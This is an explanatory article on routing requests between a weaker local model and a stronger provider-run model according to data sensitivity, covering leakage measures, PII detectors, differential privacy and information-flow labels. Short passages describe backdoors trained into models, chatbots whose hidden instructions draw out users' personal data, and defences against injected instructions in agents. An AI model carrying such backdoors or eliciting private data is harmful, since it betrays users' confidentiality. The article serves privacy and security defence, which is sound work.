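# Routing tasks between weaker trusted models and stronger untrusted models by data sensitivity

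## What the arrangement is and what "trusted" means

Routing by data sensitivity uses two AI models together when only one of them may see private information. The trusted model is weaker and usually runs on a machine that the data's owner controls. The untrusted model is stronger, but an outside company, the provider, runs it and can read whatever is sent to it. Software between the two decides which requests, or which parts of a request, may go to the provider.

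Companies with the strongest language models mostly run them on their own servers, so customers have to send them the text they want processed. Customers can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but these models are less capable. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tracks the gap in its running series *Open-weight models*. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

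That figure describes the best open-weight models, many of which are too large for an office computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. It said the lag may be longer in real use, because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are not public. A lag of this size makes no difference for many everyday tasks, but where it does, the owner of the data has a reason to send some of it to a stronger outside model.

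### A letter from a patient's file

Suppose an insurer has refused to pay for a drug, and a clinic administrator wants an AI model to write an appeal letter using the patient's file. The file contains the patient's name, phone number and policy number, a diagnosis of Crohn's disease, and a record of drugs that failed. It also shows that the patient is 58, drives a school bus and lives in a small town.

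The stronger model may well write a more persuasive letter. To argue the case, it needs the diagnosis and the drugs that failed, but not the phone number. The finished letter must include the policy number, but the clinic's own software can add it afterwards. Sending the phone number would be over-disclosure, meaning that private information leaves the clinic when the task doesn't need it. Withholding the diagnosis would be over-removal, which would weaken the letter.

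*PAPILLON* (Siyan, Raghuram et al., 2024) named the general problem privacy-conscious delegation and defined it formally. A user's query q contains private items p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The system can use a trusted but weaker model, an untrusted but stronger one, or both. It must produce the best response r it can while revealing as little of the private information as possible to the untrusted model.

Both halves of that goal need a measure. For quality, the usual yardstick is the answer that the stronger model gives to the full, unaltered query, and *Privacy-R1* (2025) scores each response against it. For disclosure, Siyan and colleagues count items. If q′ is the text that goes out, then

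Leak(q′) = (number of the items p₁ … pₙ that q′ contains) ÷ n

with a language model judging whether each item is there. *Privacy-R1* counts over all the prompts that a task sends out. That is the safer choice, since a system could otherwise give away one item per message and look discreet every time.

If the trusted model does the whole task alone, leakage is zero and quality is limited to what that model can achieve. This is the local-only baseline. If everything is sent to the untrusted model, leakage is 1 and quality reaches the yardstick. A delegation system has to produce better quality than the local-only baseline and leak less than sending everything, by enough to justify the effort of running it.

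The formula gives a phone number and a diagnosis equal weight. Suppose the list for the clinic's request has five items: name, phone number, policy number, diagnosis and failed drugs. A request that mentions only the last two scores 2/5, or 40%, even though the task requires both. *Need to Know* (2026) counts sensitive content as leakage only if the task does not need it. By that measure the same request scores zero, although the provider still learns that some patient has Crohn's disease. Leakage percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing which items each study counted.

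### Two senses of trust

Work on AI uses "trusted" in two easily confused senses, and a model can be trusted in one but not the other. The confidentiality sense concerns who can read the data a model receives. The behavioural sense, which AI control research uses, concerns whether the model itself might act against the people who operate it.

| | Good grounds to expect the model to behave | No such grounds |
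|---|---|---|
| **Only the owner can read the data** | A small, well-understood open-weight model on the clinic's server | A strong open-weight model on the clinic's server |
| **A provider can read the data** | A small, well-understood model on a provider's server | The provider's strongest model |

Running a strong open-weight model on the clinic's own server keeps the patient's file away from the company that made the model, but does not change what the model learned in training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a malicious or compromised provider could train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that passes normal quality checks and appears only when the input contains a certain phrase or other trigger. The paper is concerned with providers that train models for clients, but a downloaded model raises the same worry. The opposite case, a harmless model whose provider keeps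 a copy of every letter, is less alarming but just as real.

In routing by sensitivity, "trusted" refers to confidentiality. A model is trusted when the user controls who can read its inputs, usually by owning the machine it runs on, though ownership isn't required. *Privacy-R1* allows the trusted model to run on a private server, and Siyan and colleagues mention rented computing services that the user has decided to trust.

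Owning the hardware also doesn't guarantee that prompts stay private. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) studies software for running models at home and lists ways prompts might leak. Another program under the same user account could look for old prompts in memory or on disk. On a shared server, one client could recover another client's conversation. Work on delegation tends to set these risks aside. *Ask Without Telling* (2026), for example, assumes that every local component behaves as intended and does not consider compromised devices. That is a strong assumption for a clinic where several people share one server.

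### Curious and malicious providers

Claims about privacy also depend on what the provider might do. Cryptographers have long distinguished semi-honest parties, which follow the agreed procedure, from malicious ones, which may depart from it in any way (Aumann and Lindell, 2009, *Security Against Covert Adversaries*). Research on language models usually calls the semi-honest party "honest but curious". *Whistledown* (2025) defines such a provider as one that serves the model correctly but may analyse and keep every prompt. A provider can fit this definition without ill will, since routine logging is enough, and a later breach can expose the logs.

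*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital use, assumes that remote models follow their instructions but may request more facts, retain everything and pool it with one another. A system may therefore be unsafe against a provider that reads all the messages together, even if each message looks safe on its own.

A malicious provider may also design its answers to draw out private data. In the clinic's case, it could reply that it needs the patient's date of birth and phone number before it can draft anything, and a helpful trusted model might send them. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) built chatbots whose hidden instructions made them ask human users for personal information during ordinary conversation.

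Most designs assume that the provider is at worst honest-but-curious. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) gives the standard economic justification that a cloud company depends on its customers' trust, which any detected tampering would destroy. This argument depends on detection, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* lists several kinds of cheating that a customer would struggle to notice, such as running a cheaper model than the one promised and altering answers to steer the customer's decisions. A request for one more fact about the patient is even harder to classify, because an honest specialist might ask for the same thing. The economic incentive makes crude cheating by a large provider unlikely, but it is a much weaker deterrent to subtle cheating and no protection against an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems.

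### What identifies a person

A personal identifier, such as a name, phone number or account number, identifies someone directly. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with other details. Many people are 58 and many drive school buses, but a small town may have only one 58-year-old school bus driver with Crohn's disease, so deleting the name from the clinic's request would not make that patient anonymous.

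Wang and colleagues report a test in which an attacker's model read the consultations that an ordinary delegation system sent out about one emergency patient. The model extracted clinical and personal facts that fitted only 9 of the 205,504 patients in a hospital registry. The attacker could check the facts against the registry, which most providers could not do, so the result measures how distinctive the facts were more than how likely a provider is to find the person. Siyan, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, collected 166 real chatbot queries in which users disclosed things about themselves. A standard detector found no personal identifiers in some of them, so a leakage score that counts only names and numbers would show no leakage for those queries.

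### The rule against flow to a less cleared reader

Computer security had a strict answer to this kind of problem decades before language models. Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) began a mathematical model of systems that hold secrets at several classification levels. The model's later standard form has two rules: nobody may read material above their own clearance ("no read-up"), and nobody may write material to a lower level ("no write-down"). *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) summarizes the principle as allowing information to flow upward in classification but not downward.

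The second rule is the one that matters for delegation. *History-sensitive versus future-sensitive approaches to security in distributed systems* (2010) states that if a program has read an object o′ and now writes to an object o, the level of o must be at least the level of o′. In the clinic, the patient's file has a high level and the provider a low one. Once the trusted model has opened the file, every message it writes to the provider breaks the rule, even one with all the names removed, because the rule depends on what the writer has read and not on what the message contains.

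Read strictly, the rule lets the clinic send out only requests that never touched the file. Letting the trusted model read the file and then consult the provider is an exception, and the protection is only as good as the component that grants the exception. In routing by sensitivity, that component is the gate, which reads a request, or the sensitivity labels on its data, and decides what may go out, usually without a person checking. *Persona-Execution Separation* has a comparable exception in a different setting, where information leaves a personal domain for an organisation's only after an approval step.

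The rule also allows the provider's reply, which travels upward to the trusted model. *SPA* (2026), a design for AI agents, therefore pairs confidentiality with integrity, the principle that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require trustworthy data. If a malicious provider asks for a phone number, the request is at first a failure of integrity. It becomes a failure of confidentiality only if the trusted model supplies the number.

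### Differential privacy

If something has to flow down, one can at least try to limit how much it tells. Differential privacy does this with random noise. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a text x into an altered text y on the user's own machine, before anything leaves it. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every pair of possible inputs x and x′ and every output y,

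Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

No output is more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under another, so seeing the output can shift the odds between any two inputs by at most that factor. At ε = 0, the provider learns nothing from the output. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and a provider that thought two diagnoses equally likely could become at most 73% sure of one of them. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which barely limits what the provider could infer.

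*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties that follow from the definition. Nothing the provider later does with y can weaken the bound, but privacy losses add up, so t outputs that each have privacy level ε together have level tε. The paper's method keeps each character of a prompt with a certain probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the 93 other printable characters. At ε = 5 per character, a character survives about 61% of the time. A ten-digit phone number then has a total ε of 50, and the formal bound rules out almost nothing. The remaining protection comes from the difficulty of guessing a rare string from a corrupted copy. The method relies on this difficulty, and the paper reports tests of it.

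*STAMP* (Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) divides ε among words according to how sensitive they are and how much the task needs them, with a smaller share meaning more noise. In its experiments, sensitive words that the task does not need, such as the phone number, get 1 part, and sensitive words that it does need, such as the diagnosis, get 2. Words that are not sensitive get 4 parts if the task needs them and 3 if it does not. The ordering is sensible, but it still adds noise to the diagnosis, and an appeal that argues for the wrong disease is worthless. The approach suits tasks where some inaccuracy is acceptable, such as sorting reviews by topic, better than it suits the clinic's letter.

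Stated ε values are also hard to compare across rewriting methods. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tested several methods against attacks and found that the same ε corresponded to very different levels of actual protection, because the methods report ε for units of different size.

### Five designs

In the simplest design, the gate sends the whole request unaltered to one model or the other, and the clinic's letter would stay with the trusted model. A second design rewrites the request so that the provider receives a version with the private details removed or blurred. A third divides the task, so that the stronger model plans the letter while the trusted model works with the file. A fourth, split inference, runs the first layers of a single network on the user's device and the rest on a server, which receives lists of numbers instead of text. The last uses secure hardware, so that the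 strong model can work on the full file in a part of the provider's machine that the provider cannot read.

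## Deciding which information is sensitive

The gate must identify which parts of a request are private before it can withhold them. It can run a detector on the text or read sensitivity labels that someone attached to the data in advance. Chat tools mostly need a detector, because users can type or paste anything, and pasted text rarely has labels.

Recall is the share of private items that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. Low recall lets private items reach the provider, while low precision removes harmless details that the stronger model may need. Later steps rarely repair a miss. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), which compares ways of replacing private details with invented ones, notes that all of them are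 limited by the recall of the detector that runs before them.

### Patterns and name recognisers

The simplest detector is a fixed pattern of characters, such as four groups of four digits for a bank card. It outputs the position and type of each match. Patterns suit identifiers with a rigid format. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a safety and privacy filter, uses rules for such identifiers, with F1 scores of 100% on email addresses, 95.5% on bank cards and 88% on Russian taxpayer numbers. But a pattern cannot find a diagnosis or tell a card number from an order number with the same sixteen digits.

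A named-entity recogniser fills part of this gap. This small trained model uses the surrounding words to mark the names of people, places and organisations. Microsoft's Presidio, a free and widely used tool, combines a recogniser with patterns and hand-written rules, but it does badly on mixed material. *PIIBench* (2026), which merges ten public datasets, measured its precision at 15% and its recall at 13%. The test is strict, counting a match only if its type and exact boundaries agree with the answer key. Even so, Presidio found none of the 23 credit cards in the test, although it has a rule for them. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio caught 7% of the most sensitive items and 2% of the identifiers that appeared only in part.

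GLiNER, a family of open models, lets the user name the categories of information to find. The clinic could enter "diagnosis" or "medicine", and the model would take those names as input along with the text and return the matching phrases. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) compared several versions on legal and medical text. Its new model found 72% of the private items in the legal text and 68% in the medical text, while the other versions found 31% to 43%.

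### Small trained classifiers

Other detectors learn a fixed list of categories from labelled examples. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, is small enough to run on a laptop. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the text in one pass and gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score for each of 33 tags. One tag means "not private", and the other 32 cover eight kinds of private information, with separate tags for the beginning, middle and end of an item and for a single-token item. A further step picks the best sequence of tags for the whole text, so that a phone number is marked as one item.

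The filter looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None of them covers a diagnosis or a job. In the clinic's file, the filter would at best remove the name, phone number and policy number, but leave in the description of a 58-year-old school bus driver with Crohn's disease.

De Bourcy and colleagues scored the model token by token on a large synthetic benchmark and measured 98% recall and 94% precision. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same model on 32 datasets and counted only exact matches. Recall was 82% on invented medical consultations and 49% on English financial documents. The filter did best on email addresses and phone numbers and worst on names and postal addresses, which vary more between countries.

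The filter's precision on the medical text was only 32%, but this figure understates how well it did. The dataset treats only facts about the person asking as private, so flagging a relative's phone number counts as an error. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained the filter on a tenth of the training examples from the same collection, precision and recall both rose to 96%. An organisation that can label some of its own documents has good reason to train the filter on them.

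How a private item is defined can matter as much as which detector is used. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) built a detector for 12 kinds of identifier that is about a tenth the size of OpenAI's. For each kind, they set every detector to raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then measured recall on other data. Their model found 92% of the Social Security numbers in one dataset, while a GLiNER model from Nvidia found 49%.

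Those scores use Hsu and Berlin's own definitions. The same outputs scored 24% and 13% against the dataset's original labels, which mark many strings that can't be identified from the text, such as the supposed passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!"

### Asking a language model

A language model can read the whole request and plain-language instructions, then return a list of private phrases or a yes-or-no verdict. It handles indirect wording better. In *REDACT*, GPT-4.1 found 74% of the most sensitive items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%, while Presidio found 7%. On Uppala's medical text, GPT-4o had 95% recall, 13 points higher than the Privacy Filter.

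However, all three of those models run on a provider's servers, so the clinic cannot ask GPT-4o whether a file is safe to send to OpenAI without sending it there. The trusted model has to judge instead, and it may well do worse. Newer and stronger models also make mistakes. On *PrivacyBench V2.5*, a test from the software company Tonic.ai, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.1% and Tonic's own product scored 95.3%. The score covers both finding and replacing private details, and the result deserves some suspicion because Tonic's product came first on Tonic's own test.

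A language model can also label the same text differently from one run to the next. Siyan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to sort conversations that the same model had sorted for an earlier study. It gave the same label to only 55% of those it had previously labelled as job, visa and other applications. The researchers suspect that the hosted model had changed or that its answers were partly random. A pattern or a small classifier on the clinic's own machine avoids this problem because the clinic decides when to change it.

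### How misses add up

Suppose a detector finds each private item with probability r, and its misses are independent. The chance that at least one of n items slips through is then

1 − rⁿ

If a detector has 95% recall and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten private items in a document is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is 18% at 98% recall and 86% at the 82% recall that Uppala measured on medical text. Keeping it below 1% would require a recall of about 99.9%.

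In practice, misses are not independent, because one feature of a document can cause a filter to miss many items at once. De Bourcy and colleagues tested how much the Privacy Filter relies on nearby words that identify an item. Recall was 86% when those words came before the item, as in "This is my home landline number", 71% when they came after it, and 58% when there were none. For phone numbers alone, recall fell from 92% to 32%. A spreadsheet column of bare phone numbers could therefore reach the untrusted model mostly unredacted.

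Detection accuracy also varies by language. Hsu and Berlin's detector found at least 97% of three kinds of identifier in each of six European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. The evidence on the Privacy Filter conflicts. Uppala reports an F1 of 3% on Ukrainian and 4% on Persian, while de Bourcy and colleagues measured a recall of 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic. Uppala's test used people's names from news and encyclopedia text. Many of those people are probably public figures, whom the filter's definitions exclude, and the filter's F1 was only 40% even in English. Accuracy does seem to differ between scripts, but the size of the difference on private messages is unclear.

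The risk depends on whether misses cluster in certain documents, which average recall doesn't show. Suppose each document contains ten sensitive items, and recall is 99% on the easy nine-tenths of documents and 59% on the hard tenth, for an average of 95%. About 19% of documents would then leak at least one item, compared with 40% if recall were 95% on every document. But almost every hard document would leak, with an average of about four items exposed in each.

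For the same reason, adding a second detector helps less than expected. Two independent detectors that each miss 5% of sensitive items would together miss 0.25%, but two that depend on the same clues will mostly miss the same items.

### Contextual integrity

Even a perfect detector would not settle what to send. In the clinic's letter, the diagnosis is probably both the most sensitive item and the one the stronger model most needs. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, from a 2004 law review article, addresses such cases. It holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. The norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. A doctor can properly share a diagnosis with a pharmacist but not with the patient's employer.

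*Need to Know* bases its measure of leakage on this theory. The user is the sender, the provider's model is the recipient, and the needs of the task are the terms. A prompt should therefore include the user's peanut allergy when it asks for hiking snacks, but not when it asks for a script that renames files. A detector that classifies information by type would treat the allergy the same way in both prompts.

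This version leaves out part of Nissenbaum's theory. A task may need a fact that the user has no right to send. The appeal letter needs the diagnosis, but the patient may have agreed to share it only with the clinic and the insurer. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 265 workplace scenarios, gives each fact one label for whether it is appropriate to the task and another for who may see it. It also separates a useful fact from a private detail attached to it. Someone scheduling a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

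Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *PII-Bench* that models detected personal data adequately but struggled to tell which items a query needed, especially when the text involved several people. Gupta and colleagues found that agents more often shared facts they shouldn't have when those facts looked relevant to the task.

People do not fully agree on which information is sensitive. Human annotators matched the *PiSAs* labels on appropriateness in 86.5% of cases and on who may see a fact in 80.6%. In *REDACT*, agreement on an item's sensitivity was 90.5%, but kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.25. Small differences between detectors' scores on such labels are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better.

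### Labels attached at the source

An organisation often knows that data is sensitive before anyone writes a prompt. Everything in a clinic's patient records is confidential, whatever the text looks like, so software can attach a sensitivity label when it opens a file. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a defence for AI agents that takes its labels from existing information, such as an email's sender or a document's access list. Such labels cover a diagnosis as well as a phone number, but they don't cover text that a user types from memory.

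Text derived from labelled data also needs a label. The usual rule is that a text made from several sources takes the strictest label among them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe this using sets of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. In the clinic, suppose that only the doctor and the administrator may read the patient's file, while anyone may read the insurer's published rules. Only the doctor and the administrator may then read a letter that draws on both, so the gate must keep it from the provider.

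Language models make this rule more restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model processes its input as one stream that may mix several sources, so it is hard to tell which source shaped which part of the output. A cautious system therefore follows the "no write-down" rule and gives every message the combined label of everything the model has read. Even a question about the insurer's opening hours then counts as confidential. If the model reads a few more files, each with different permitted readers, there may be nobody left who is allowed to see the output. This gradual tightening is known as label creep.

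One remedy is to hide some data from the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft agent that can store a document in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If it needs a fact from the document, a separate model with no access to tools reads the variable and answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer can reveal very little, so the system can give it a less restrictive label than the document's.

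Kolluri and colleagues measured the benefit on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. They counted the tasks that an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini completed without needing a person's approval. An agent with no labels, which had to ask before every consequential action, completed 24.3% of tasks this way. Plain label tracking raised the figure to 35.5%, and FIDES raised it to 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, which also shows the model the labels so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1%.

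These experiments concern attacks through instructions hidden in emails and web pages, and both FIDES and Prudentia treat the planning model as trusted. That assumption doesn't hold for routing by sensitivity when the planning model belongs to the provider. The system must then treat each call to that model as an outgoing message and apply the same check as it would to an email to a stranger.

### Declassification

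The exception that delegation needs is formally called declassification, the controlled release of specified information to someone its label would otherwise exclude. The clinic might allow the diagnosis and the failed drugs to go to the provider once the name is removed. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running AI agents, notes that such exceptions differ in what they release, who may release it, and where and when the release may happen. Its own exceptions are narrow, each allowing one release of one exact payload (everything sent in the call) to one recipient.

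Someone still has to decide when an exception is justified. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because when it is justified depends heavily on the situation. They prefer that a person approve individual actions, but warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve without careful thought.

FlowSeal gives most of these decisions to a language model. Software outside the agent intercepts every outgoing message. If the recipient is unknown and the labels would block the message, a separate checking model compares it with the protected records and returns "safe" or "blocked". Because the checking model sees those records, its task is easier than a detector's, and in a routing system it would have to be a trusted model.

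Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against an outsider who invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. They then changed one component at a time.

| Version of FlowSeal | Private items leaked in the attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checking model always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checking model always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
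| No interception of outgoing messages | 28.4% | 81.2% |

Without declassification, the labels stopped all useful work, partly because every recipient in the simulation was unknown and the data's owners ignored all requests for permission. In the opposite setting, leakage rose to nearly the level without any interception, which shows how much depends on the checking model. The system's formal guarantee also depends on that model. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers "safe".

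The checking model can miss a paraphrase, and it can block a harmless message that merely mentions a record by name. In a test where owners agreed to every request, the agent under FlowSeal delivered only 33% of the information it could have shared, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences, mainly because it asked for permission less often. *Agent libOS* relies less on such a model, letting a classifier block a release or refer it to a person but never approve one.

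## Sending each whole request to one model or the other

FlowSeal compares each outgoing message with the records it might reveal. Whole-request routing is simpler because the gate only scores a request and sends all of it to one model. Nobody has to rewrite the text, so the chosen model has all the facts in the request. But the weaker model answers every request that stays local, and any request sent out exposes everything in it.

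### The rule as an inequality

Malepati (2025), in *IslandRun*, describes a router for someone with several places to run a model, such as a laptop, a private server and a public cloud service. Let s be the sensitivity of a request and Pⱼ the privacy level of destination j, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The destination may receive the request only if

Pⱼ ≥ s

The user's own devices have a trust level of 1, a private server about 0.7 or 0.8, and public cloud services 0.3 to 0.5. Patterns and keywords set a minimum for the request's sensitivity score s, which is 0.8 if it contains a phone number or email address and 0.9 if it contains a medicine, a diagnosis code or a bank account. A small local model also classifies the request as public (0.2), internal (0.5), confidential (0.8) or restricted (1). The clinic's appeal letter names several drugs, so it would score at least 0.9 and stay on a fully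 trusted machine. A general question about how long insurers have to answer appeals would score 0.2 and could go anywhere.

Among the permitted destinations, the router picks the one with the lowest value of

w₁ × cost + w₂ × delay + w₃ × (1 − Pⱼ)

where the user chooses the weights. The inequality has to come first. With the weighted sum alone, a cheap enough cloud service could outweigh any loss of privacy, and Malepati notes that such a sum can't express a preference like "never, at any price".

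The owner of each destination sets its privacy level, so the numbers are less exact than they look. IslandRun also gives each destination a trust score based on its type, certification and country, but the paper has two formulas for it. One takes the smallest of the three values and the other multiplies them. A private server (0.8) with a good security certificate (0.9) in the user's own country (1.0) scores 0.8 by the first formula and 0.72 by the second, so a hospital that requires 0.8 would accept it only under the first.

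Malepati says that IslandRun has no experimental validation. The design is supposed to guarantee zero privacy violations, but it can do so only if the detector scores every request correctly, which no detector in the previous section does.

### Refusal and fallback

When every permitted destination is busy or offline, IslandRun's stated principle is to refuse the request. Malepati criticises fixed routing rules that silently switch to the cloud when local machines run out of capacity.

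The design does not follow this principle consistently. When no destination is available, its pseudocode sends the request to the user's own device, which is still private but may be slow or crash. Elsewhere, the router switches to the cloud when free local capacity falls below 70%, and it sends work of "secondary" priority there when capacity falls below 50%. The paper gives code review as an example of secondary work, but it also assigns a company's proprietary code the highest possible sensitivity. If a programmer implemented the load thresholds without checking the inequality again, the system would send that code to a cloud provider under heavy load.

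An attacker could cause this by flooding the local machine with requests or falsifying its capacity report. Malepati considers both attacks and relies on the inequality to stop the second. That works if the software applies the inequality every time it picks a destination, including when it retries a call that timed out.

The detector can also fail. If IslandRun's detector crashes, the router treats every request as fully sensitive. The router should do the same if the detector takes too long to answer.

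If the system refuses a request, an administrator with a deadline may paste the patient's file into a public chatbot, which has no gate. For work that isn't urgent, queuing the request is usually better than refusal or fallback, and IslandRun lets its most critical tasks wait for local capacity.

Operators can also block calls to outside providers with a network policy that works separately from the gate, as NVIDIA describes for OpenShell, its software for confining AI agents. A router inside the confined environment sends the agent's model calls to a local server, and the policy blocks every outside address that the operator has not listed. A stray call to a provider then fails instead of leaking data. But a system that sometimes uses the provider must list it, so this protection suits a separate environment used only for private work.

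### Four levels of trust

An organisation may trust some outside companies more than others. In *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing*, Langiu (2026) proposes four tiers. A local model first shortens and cleans the request and may split it into parts. The router then picks a tier based on the remaining risk.

| Tier | Where the model runs | What may go there |
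|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free or untrusted public services | Fully cleaned requests |
| 1 | Standard commercial services | Low-risk requests, under a confidentiality contract |
| 2 | Services in a required region, such as the EU | Requests that regional law covers |
| 3 | The institution's own hardware, or a rented server that only it uses and manages | The highest-risk requests |

In tiers 0 to 2, the provider can still read the text. Tiers 1 and 2 give the provider legal reasons not to misuse it, which matter to a clinic with regulatory duties but do not protect the text from an intruder in the provider's systems.

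Langiu tested secret removal, cost and answer quality, but not whether the router picks the right tier. The main test used 1,000 computer-generated prompts containing 3,250 invented secrets. A local model with 7 billion parameters cut cloud costs by 45% but left 12.9% of the secrets in the outgoing text. In a separate test of 40 prompts, a judging model picked the answer to the shortened prompt as better in 34 cases.

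The missed secrets are also a problem for the untested part, because the same local component cleans the text and assesses the remaining risk. If it misses a password, it could then rate the request as safe enough for tier 0. A separate check on the cleaned text would help, as long as it didn't miss the same kinds of secrets.

UC San Diego's less ambitious gateway connects campus applications to commercial cloud services and to open models on university hardware. Each application needs a named owner and a statement of which data it may use, so much of the decision about where to send a request happens before anyone types a prompt. This avoids some detector errors, but it depends on staff using each application for its stated purpose.

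### PRISM's three routes

*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues) adds a middle route between the device and the cloud. Its gate runs on the user's device and uses a named-entity recogniser to find names, places, dates and similar items. Each category has a weight between 0 and 1, and the gate adds up the weights of the items found to get the request's risk score.

The gate also checks for a person's name or a first-person pronoun. If it finds either, it marks every detected item for protection, and otherwise it marks none. Tokyo is therefore marked in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo" but not in "Which country is Tokyo located in?" This shortcut is sensible for personal chats but poorly suited to the clinic. Nothing would be marked in a request about "a 58-year-old school bus driver with Crohn's disease", because it contains no name and no first-person pronoun.

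A small trained function turns the risk score and the marks into a probability for each of the three routes, and the gate picks the most likely one. In the paper's illustration, a maths question goes to the cloud, a question about the user's bipolar disorder stays on the device, and a holiday plan takes the collaborative route.

On that route, the device replaces marked items at random before sending the request. The cloud model writes an outline from the altered text, and the small local model uses the outline and the original request to write the answer. The replacement has two steps, each with its own share of the total privacy budget ε:

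ε₁ = ε × w ÷ (w + (1 − w)α)  and  ε₂ = ε − ε₁

Here w is the category's weight and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The first step keeps the item's category with probability e^ε₁ ÷ (e^ε₁ + K₁ − 1), where K₁ is the number of categories, and otherwise picks another category at random. The second step does the same for the value, using ε₂ and the values in the chosen category.

A larger ε means less noise and therefore less protection, but Zhan and colleagues say that sensitive categories get a larger ε₁ to protect the category more. Suppose ε = 2, α = 1, and there are three categories with three values each. A name with weight 0.8 keeps its category 71% of the time and, when it does, keeps its value 43% of the time, so the real name survives in about 30% of cases. An item with weight 0.2 keeps its category 43% of the time and, when it does, keeps its value 71% of the time, so it survives equally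 often. In this example, the weight shifts noise between the category and the value but gives the more sensitive item no extra protection overall.

The noise can also ruin the request. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with a six-day trip to New York in August with a friend called Alice, on a budget of 3,481 euros. The cloud model receives a request about Bibury Town "in 2006 with my friend Monday. It's a fever, Mike trip." An outline written from this request can contain little beyond general trip-planning advice.

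Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 prompts, divided equally between tourism, medicine, banking and general knowledge. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Quality | Time (seconds) | Energy used by the device (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 8.14 | 5.13 | 296 |
| PRISM | 6.88 | 7.92 | 687 |
| Noise on detected items only | 5.94 | 21.22 | 1,771 |
| Noise on all words | 5.72 | 20.56 | 1,708 |
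| Device only | 5.09 | 17.84 | 1,574 |

PRISM beat the local-only baseline by 1.79 points and was more than twice as fast. However, these are averages over all three routes, and the paper does not report how many prompts took each one. Sending a random 59% of the prompts to the cloud unaltered and keeping the rest on the device would give the same average quality but would take about 10.4 seconds. The researchers also report stable performance as ε varied from 0.01 (almost pure noise) to 100 (almost no noise), so either few prompts took the collaborative route or the altered details had little effect on the scores.

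The study did not measure leakage or count misrouted requests. It provides some evidence that mixing routes saves time and energy, but none that the gate protects anyone.

### Perplexity's Hybrid Compute

The AI search company Perplexity launched a commercial version of this idea, Hybrid Compute, on 1 September 2026. It lets Perplexity's agent, Computer, use both cloud models and a model on the user's Mac. Nuñez (2026) reports in *Your files stay put* that a cloud model splits each task into parts and gives those involving private files to the local model. Splitting tasks is a separate design, but the gate sends each part whole, either to the local model or to the cloud.

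The gate is a classifier on the Mac that looks for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords before anything leaves the machine. *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (Sellers, 2026) lists prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs among the things the gate checks. Software often includes such material in a request without the user seeing it. If the gate flags something, the user decides whether to share it. Users can also review what the gate holds back and catch what it missed, according to *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* (Bonifacic, 2026).

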